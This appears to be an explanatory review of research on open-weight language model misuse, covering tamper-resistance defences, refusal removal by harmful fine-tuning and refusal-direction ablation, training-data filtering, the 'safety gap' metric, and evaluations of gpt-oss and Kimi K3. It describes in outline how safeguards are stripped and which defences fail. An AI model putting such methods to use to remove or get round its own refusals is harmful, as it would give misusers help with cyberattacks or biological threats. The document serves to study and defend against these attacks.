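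Of the five hardened models, the one trained with TAR resisted tampering best. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 below the ordinary Llama 3's 0.88. But before any tampering, it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45 percent for the ordinary model. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from incorrect answers.

The cap is relative to each model's own starting point, so a tampered TAR model could pass with far less knowledge than a tampered ordinary one. Its harmfulness score probably overstates how useful it would be to a criminal. This does little to help the developer, because the model would be about as useless to everyone else.

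Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models each, using the original papers' default settings. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40 percent to between 7 and 9 percent, yet the models' average harmfulness after malicious tampering was at least 0.70. Self-Degraded Defense left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the unprotected level on both chat models. Only results under the cap counted, so the attacks had produced compliance without ruining the model, which a self-degrading defence is meant to prevent.

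Tuning the defences helped against weaker attacks. On Qwen3-8B, tuning one defence, Booster, lowered the harmfulness score after a deliberately weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher with every tuned defence. Such defences could be useful where refusals erode by accident or where an attacker has few options, as on a closed model's fine-tuning service, but they offer much less protection once the weights are public.

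Ordinary alignment training also affected the results, though not consistently. After tampering, Qwen3 assistants were generally less harmful than their base models, partly because they refused more and partly because their harmful answers were lower in quality. Llama 3 assistants were more harmful than their base models, apparently because they wrote better answers. The Llama result fits Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument, since the training still made the models more useful after their refusals were removed. However, the difference between assistant and base model was very small for the larger Llama models.

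### Claimed and tested resistance

Gaps like the one between TAR's original and later results are common in this field. Papers often report that their new defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers test them. They add that methods that survive longer tend to damage a model's general knowledge and fluency.

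The comparison is a little unfair because one figure is in examples and the other is in training steps, which usually process several examples each. At 16 examples a step, 500 steps would use 8,000 examples. Hossain and colleagues repeat the comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look much wider. The true gap is hard to state as one number, but TamperBench gives good reason to think it is real.

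One reason defences fail in later tests is that the researchers who build them have to choose which attacks to try. Casper and colleagues note that methods trained against simulated tampering have each covered only a narrow range of it, and that a defence can withstand one kind of attack and fail against another. Small changes in how an attacker fine-tunes can also reverse a result. Tamirisa and colleagues were unusually thorough and tested their defence, TAR, against up to 26 attacks, including some that had broken earlier versions, but other researchers looking for weaknesses still found more.

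Attackers may not need fine-tuning to get harmful answers from hardened models. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that simpler, well-known methods raised the rate of such answers from below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

It is also unclear how much protection a model gains from resisting a given number of fine-tuning steps. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training data could be a bigger obstacle, but nobody has established how big. They want developers to test how well models resist tampering before release, and they knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose makers had reported doing so.

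### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can rely much less on refusals by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They reasoned that knowledge a model never had is much harder to draw out than knowledge it has been trained to withhold.

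The researchers filtered the data in two stages to save computing. A program first searched every document for terms taken from specialist papers. More than 90 percent of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then read the rest and decided which to remove. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing as training the model. The researchers also trained a version without using the classifier, removing every document that the word search had flagged, or about 8 percent of the pretraining text.

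Before any tampering, filtering worked about as well as circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. On questions where the models couldn't compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance.

When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge, the filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The researchers report that this was more than ten times the resistance of safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' knowledge.

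The researchers saw no loss in abilities unrelated to biology, unlike with TAR. They had left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, and because two outside groups had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Filtering makes a model less useful to honest users in and around the filtered subject. The researchers chose to remove too much text rather than too little, so their filters also discarded many harmless documents.

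The longest attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a determined individual could manage. The test questions also measure knowledge related to biological weapons, and someone could answer them all without being able to make a weapon. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the original test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

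O'Brien, Casper and colleagues didn't train their models to follow instructions, so they didn't test refusals. Their study is good evidence that ignorance is durable at this scale, but it can't show how a finished assistant built on such a model would behave. Hossain and colleagues can't show this either, because they didn't test filtered models. O'Brien and Casper are also the first two names on *Open Technical Problems*, so its favourable view of filtering isn't an independent endorsement.

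### Ways around a filter

A model can use information it didn't learn in training if the user supplies it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. Models trained on filtered data did well when given the summary. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but no combination of defences resisted an attack that used both fine-tuning and the supplied text.

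How much this weakens filtering depends on who uses the model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that if the missing information is easy to find, a person could look it up directly, so the model adds little. Casper and colleagues are less sure, because human experts are better than beginners at finding answers in their own field, and a model that knows the field may likewise be better at searching it than one that doesn't. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be a worse guide for a beginner than an unfiltered one, but Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

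Adding false information to filtered training data has not worked. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite papers about biological threats to include errors, then added the results to the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the papers made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

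Filtering has also had mixed results. Casper and colleagues report that more than one team has greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but that a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers rarely say how much text they removed, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. Larger models learn more from each document, so they might need stricter filters. They might also infer some dangerous facts by combining harmless ones, and a filter that checks documents one at a time would not prevent this.

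### Knowledge and willingness

Refusal training changes which requests a model will answer, while filtering changes what it has learned. Someone who removes the refusals from a filtered assistant may keep all its helpfulness, so *s* in the misuse formula stays close to 1. But *G* shrinks for the kind of harm the filtering targets, because the assistant has less information that could be used for it.

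Filtering also makes the base model less dangerous, which durable refusals can't do. In the earlier example with invented numbers, if the developer also published the base model, perfect refusals would reduce harm only from 130 units to 110, because misusers could switch to the base model. A perfect filter would reduce harm towards 100, the amount misusers do with existing tools.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model works best when few honest users need that knowledge. Biology comes fairly close. A model can help students, doctors and most researchers without knowing how to make a virus spread more easily, so a developer can remove that knowledge without making the model much less useful to them. But one of the six topics in the biology test is research on viral vectors, which doctors use to deliver genes, and researchers in that field would get a worse assistant.

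In coding, it is hard to see what a developer could leave out of the training data. Li and colleagues set their models tasks such as deciding whether code is vulnerable and finding the faulty line, which defenders need to do but which are also an attacker's first steps. A filter strict enough to stop a model finding weaknesses would also stop it repairing them. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and mention that hacking and defence may be too closely intertwined to separate. Developers might still be able to separate them partly, for example by removing detailed accounts of particular attacks, but a good programmer could probably reconstruct much of what was missing, and so might a model that programs well.

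Phishing leaves even less to filter from the training data, because phishing emails read like ordinary emails. Filtering also doesn't seem to help with simple tendencies. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing an entire scientific field's text from the training data can build a durable safeguard, but that filtering to reduce toxicity or to make a model refuse harmful requests does not. Any model that can write an angry letter can also write a threatening one. For harms like these, developers who publish weights still have to rely on refusals.

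### Keeping refusals through harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals by accident. This is easier to prevent than deliberate removal, because a bank or hospital adapting a model to its own work usually wants to keep the refusals.

One solution is to protect refusals during fine-tuning. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, found that as fine-tuning weakens refusals, harmful requests produce less activity along the model's refusal directions, and the directions themselves shift. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and learns small changes to its internal activity, with a penalty for changing the part that refusal depends on:

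$$\text{loss} = \text{error on the new task} + \lambda \times (\text{change along the refusal directions})^2$$

Suppose again that a model's internal state consists of three numbers, and the first represents refusal. If learning a task would change the state by (−3, 1, 2), the penalty applies only to the −3. Training can still make the other two changes freely, but it has to achieve the effect of the first one some other way.

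Asif and Amiri's main test was harsher than ordinary use because they fine-tuned models on ten harmful examples. After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama 3.1 model gave harmful answers to 69 to 75 percent of requests on three benchmarks. With RefusalGuard, the rate was 2 percent or less. But the protected model was worse at other things. It solved 67 percent of grade-school maths problems, compared with 76 percent after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma 2 showed a similar pattern. A company that fine-tunes a model to improve it at a task may not want to lose nine points of accuracy.

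Another solution is to repair the model after fine-tuning. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues at Ohio State University describe a way to do this in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026). Their method takes the refusal direction from the original model and writes it back into the fine-tuned model's weights, without further training. The edit strengthens the refusal signal in proportion to how closely the model's internal activity resembles its activity on harmful requests, so it should barely affect ordinary requests.

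Chhabra and colleagues tried this on five public models that others had adapted to medicine, law or finance. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to requests in its own field, and how much more often it refused harmless instructions after the repair.

| Model | Harmful answers, before repair | Harmful answers, after repair | Change in false refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
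| Llama 2, medicine | 28.8% | 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 17.0% | 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 8.5% | 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 20.0% | 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 71.8% | 7.0% | +1.3 |

The repair helped the Gemma finance model most and the Llama finance model hardly at all. The Llama finance model's results didn't change on two of the other safety tests, and the Gemma finance model became slightly more vulnerable to one kind of jailbreak. Scores for the models' specialist knowledge mostly changed by no more than about two points. The largest loss on a general test was five points, for the Gemma finance model. These drawbacks are small for a repair that needs no training, but the models are old, and Chhabra and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to the repair.

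Both methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues make this point about all defences that act during or after fine-tuning, so they concentrate on those that developers build in before release. A company that keeps its weights private and sells a fine-tuning service can apply either method to every customer's model, even if the customer objects. But nobody can impose them on a person who has downloaded the weights to remove the refusals. Chhabra and colleagues' repair also restores the same signal that ablation suppresses.

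## What misusers would have without alignment training

No method tested so far reliably keeps refusals in a published model once someone tries to remove them. If *s* in the formula for misuse cost is often close to 1, the result depends mostly on *G*, the extra harm that misusers could do with a fully useful assistant than with a base model.

### Three versions of one model

For someone who wants to defraud bank customers by email, a base model, a finished assistant and an assistant stripped of its harmlessness training differ mainly in convenience. If the person pastes a few genuine bank emails into the base model, it will continue with more in the same style, though it may drift into something else and some of the results will be useless. The finished assistant may refuse an open request for a fraudulent email, but it will write a polite notice about a new security check, and probably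 get it right the first time. The stripped assistant will fulfil either request.

Breaking into a company's network is harder because each step depends on the result of the one before. A base model can continue a record of typed commands, but nobody has trained it to detect that a command failed, try another and stop when the job is done. An assistant trained as an agent can do some of this, and the misuser needs a stripped copy only if the assistant refuses. *G* is probably small for the emails and could be large for the network break-in.

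A base model rarely refuses requests, so there is little refusal behavior to remove. Qi and colleagues' tests of Llama 2's base model suggest that its clumsy responses would hinder a misuser more than its refusals would.

### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared two of the three versions, the finished assistant and the stripped one. The researchers, who work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, wanted to estimate how well a model can give accurate answers to harmful requests. Publishing a test with dangerous questions and correct answers would itself be dangerous, so they measured knowledge and willingness separately and multiplied them:

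$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

$$\text{safety gap} = (\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance})_{\text{stripped}} - (\text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance})_{\text{original}}$$

Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly on a harmless multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model answers.

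In an invented example, a model gets 60 percent of the questions right and complies with 5 percent of the harmful requests, so its dangerous capability is 0.60 × 0.05, or 0.03. If someone strips its refusals and compliance rises to 90 percent, its dangerous capability rises to 0.54, so the safety gap is 0.51. For a larger model with 80 percent accuracy and the same two compliance rates, dangerous capability would rise from 0.04 to 0.72, a gap of 0.68. An ordinary refusal test of the released models would show no difference between them.

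Dombrowski and colleagues tested models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows their biology results for models they fine-tuned on harmful examples. The last column is the formula applied to their rounded figures.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Compliance, original | Compliance, stripped | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 66% | 3% | 70% | 0.45 |
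| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51% | 74% | 51% | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81% | 20% | 95% | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.60 |

The gap grows with model size in both families, though not at every step. Larger Llama models had more knowledge, and they also complied more often after fine-tuning, so knowledge explains only part of the growth. The small Qwen models refused few harmful requests even before they were altered. The smallest complied with 74 percent before alteration and only 51 percent afterwards. Much of the growth in the Qwen family therefore comes from the larger original models refusing more.

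Fine-tuning barely changed accuracy, except in the smallest Qwen model, but it lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions. A judge model's rating of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 93 to 70 percent, while its rating of the 405-billion-parameter model fell by only five points. Refusal ablation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's rating by one point and raised its compliance to 98 percent, for a gap of about 0.73. Dombrowski and colleagues failed to ablate the largest Llama.

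### What the safety gap misses

A gap near zero can mean that a model's refusals are durable, or that it never refused much. The two smallest Qwen models have the lowest gaps in the table and would be the easiest to misuse without any alteration. The stripped model's capability is a better guide to danger than the gap, which mainly shows how misleading it would be to test only the released version.

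Multiple-choice accuracy is also a poor measure of practical help. The researchers took whichever of the four letters the model assigned the highest probability, so the model didn't have to write anything. A person whose experiment has failed needs to find out why, and may not be able to describe the problem well. Because guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, a model that complies with every request but has no relevant knowledge would still score about 0.25.

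Multiplying two averages also assumes that a model answers the requests it accepts as well as it answers the harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

The safety gap leaves out the base model, which is its biggest omission for the dispute about alignment training. It measures how much dangerous capability refusals were blocking, but a misuser might have got much of that from the base model. In the invented example, the larger model's safety gap was 0.68. If its base model had the same knowledge and answered 70 percent of harmful requests, the base model's dangerous capability would be 0.56, and alignment training would have added only 0.16. The difference between stripped and base models may not be consistently positive or negative, since it had opposite signs for Llama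 3 and Qwen3 in Hossain and colleagues' tests.

### How cheaply a base model becomes helpful

Perhaps anyone can make a clumsy base model helpful for a few hundred dollars. If so, a developer who withholds alignment training denies misusers very little.

The classic evidence comes from *LIMA*, in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on just 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or human preference data. Most of the examples came from question-and-answer sites, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. People judged the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, as good as GPT-4's or better 43 percent of the time, and preferred it to a similar model trained on 52,000 examples. It could also hold a conversation, although its training examples included no conversations.

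Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which style to use with people. Only 13 of the training examples for their model, LIMA, showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request, but LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive requests, including 6 of 10 with malicious intent. So some harmlessness also took few examples to add, and a misuser could leave those examples out.

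Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried to avoid retraining. An earlier workshop version, *URIAL*, compares base models with their chat versions and finds that training mostly changed the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions. Lin and colleagues therefore kept the weights unchanged and put instructions and as few as three example answers before each request. Lin et al. (2023) report in the workshop abstract that this sometimes matched or beat the fully trained chat models, especially when the base model was strong.

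Later tests were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that the method still did worse than fine-tuning on a standard conversation test, particularly with more capable base models. Adding more well-chosen examples narrowed the difference.

### Measuring the cost in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put prompts, examples and changes to the weights on one scale. They asked how much information someone must add to a model before it reaches a given score:

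$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \text{length of the shortest program that scores at least } \delta \text{ on task } T \text{ using weights } \theta$$

The program contains whatever adapts the model, such as a compressed prompt or a set of training examples. Nobody can compute the shortest program length exactly, so the researchers tried many programs and recorded the best score at each length.

One program of just 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of text, got a 32-billion-parameter base model to solve 72.2 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems. The three base models reached their best scores on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, with programs of little more than a megabyte, compared with the terabytes of data used in pretraining.

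But the best score from a base model wasn't always as good as the finished assistant's. With the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3, the researchers reached at most 49.6 percent on IFEval when they started from the base model and 70.5 percent when they started from the assistant. The maths scores were 58.4 and 82.8 percent, and the base model needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to reach its maximum. Both assistants in this comparison had trained on data for these two tests, which may explain some of their advantage.

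These figures also leave out the work a misuser would have to do to find the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the length of the finished program, and a short program can still be hard to find. But they built their programs with existing training sets, many of which a misuser could also use, so the total effort is probably still low for ordinary questions and instructions.

### Reasoning and long tasks

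LIMA and URIAL were published when assistants mainly answered questions. Developers now use large amounts of reinforcement learning to train models to reason through hard problems and carry out long tasks, and it is uncertain whether anyone could add these skills with as few resources.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that reasoning, much like conversation, is learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 1,000 samples was enough to match o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and the most natural explanation is that the base model had already learned to reason from the proofs, code and arguments in its pretraining text. On this view, later training can't bring out an ability that pretraining didn't provide.

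*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds a larger role for reinforcement learning. In its experiments on a 1-billion-parameter model, a little supervised training taught the model the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. It also cites earlier work in which style stopped improving after about 100 examples, but reasoning kept improving with more. *EvoLM* (2025) describes a similar disagreement in the wider research, with some results suggesting that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model learned in pretraining.

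The dispute about where reasoning comes from matters less to a misuser than the cost of eliciting that reasoning. Even if pretraining supplied every component of a skill, making a model use the skill reliably might still take millions of dollars of reinforcement learning. Training on a thousand good examples could be cheaper, provided that somebody has already produced them.

There is much less evidence about agents. A model can learn the style of a helpful answer from one example, but recovering from a failed command thirty steps into a task probably takes practice. The maths problems and single instructions in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' study don't test that skill. The claim that helpfulness is easy to add is therefore well supported for short answers but mostly untested for the long tasks where *G* could be largest.

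### Alignment or capability

Whether *G* is large for long tasks also depends on what counts as alignment training. Reinforcement learning for agents typically rewards results, such as a program that passes its tests. There is good reason to call this capability training, because a company with no interest in alignment would still do it to produce the finished work that customers pay for.

But an agent that reliably finishes what its user asked for is also better aligned in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's narrow sense, which is doing what the user wants. Their argument is strong for network attacks and other tasks with many steps if all the training that makes an agent reliable counts as alignment. If only training in following instructions and being polite counts, alignment adds much less, because outsiders can add a version of that themselves.

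The narrower reading seems fairer. Companies would still train agents without research on human preferences and honesty, so it makes little sense to attribute the agents' skill to alignment. But the distinction affects who is responsible more than how dangerous a published model is. Someone who downloads a finished agent gets both the instruction-following and the practised skill, and can use them without knowing which stage of training produced each.

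### OpenAI's attack on its own open model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first trained the larger version to stop refusing. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

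The researchers imitated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but assumed this attacker couldn't pretrain and post-train a comparable model from scratch. If that assumption is right, the published weights gave such attackers a model they could not have made themselves. But the assumption covers pretraining and post-training together, so it doesn't show that they couldn't have done the post-training alone.

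The released model scored zero on one biology test, a set of long-form questions about biological threats, because it always refused to answer. The altered model scored higher than human experts on the same test. Most of the other biology tests used harmless questions, which the released model did not refuse. Even the altered model scored below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

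The cybersecurity results were quite different. The released model never refused the tests, so removing its refusals could not raise its scores. Extra training improved its score on professional-level hacking puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a sequence of steps, every version scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. The model mostly failed for general reasons: it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively as an agent, and more practice with puzzles didn't fix these problems. This is some evidence that agentic skill takes substantial resources to develop, although improving a heavily trained agent is a different problem from training a base model.

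Overall, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful extra help in creating known threats. On most biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss's scores.

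Although OpenAI was judging its own product, the comparison with other open models probably overstated what gpt-oss added, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models to be dangerous. The conclusion covers the models of August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases from one release to the next could add up.

The study is good evidence that *s* is high for a large modern assistant, at least on science questions. It is much weaker evidence about *G*, because it tested neither gpt-oss's base model nor a prompted substitute for it.

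### Kimi K3 and the refusals that weren't there

In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or carry out attacks.

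The institutes gave it a simulated company network to attack, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table shows how far models got on average and how they scored on a test of writing exploits.

| Model | Steps reached, of 32 | Exploit test score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open model in June 2026 | 11 | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 32% |
| Most cyber-capable US models | 28.5 | – |

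Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two most capable models did so in six and seven. On the exploit test, the most serious outcome was running code of the attacker's choice on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the most capable models did in 20 of 41 cases on average. The institutes had switched off the US models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help from them.

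The simulated network was easier to attack than a real company's. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the institutes had deliberately built a route through it. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it and first gives it access to the network.

Kimi K3's safety gap for cyberattacks would be close to zero, because the model rarely refused to begin with. Measuring how easily people can remove its refusals would therefore reveal almost nothing about the risk. The danger comes from its ability to keep going for 17 steps. A base model with a good prompt would be unlikely to match that, though the institutes did not test one. On the narrower reading of alignment, the danger results from capability training and from publishing the weights.

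According to Forkast, Moonshot AI published the weights on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and the download is about 1.56 terabytes, so hardly anyone can run it at home. A criminal group could rent the hardware or pay someone else who runs the model. It could also wait for open models to catch up with today's best closed ones, since Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models are only 6 to 12 months behind.

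### A laboratory trial

Language models' scores on biology tests have risen quickly, but the tests don't involve laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

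Four people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, although the difference was not quite statistically significant. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it is easier to copy a manual technique from a video than from a description.

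The models ran without safety classifiers, but switching off a classifier doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, so the participants were probably using models that still had their harmlessness training. Refusals may not have made much difference, because most questions about growing cells or using a pipette sound innocent.

That makes the trial more relevant to *G* than it first appears. If refusals rarely prevented the assistants from helping, they gave about as much help as stripped copies would have. Alignment training can't have added more to a misuser's chances than the whole assistant did. The best estimate of the assistants' total contribution is therefore modest for novices doing this kind of work in mid-2025, regardless of the models' scores on multiple-choice questions.

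The trial's result is a weak upper limit. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants were novices with four hours of training in how to use the models, and a trained biologist might have got more help from them. The laboratory was also fully equipped, so neither group had to obtain materials. The newest model in the trial dates from August 2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.
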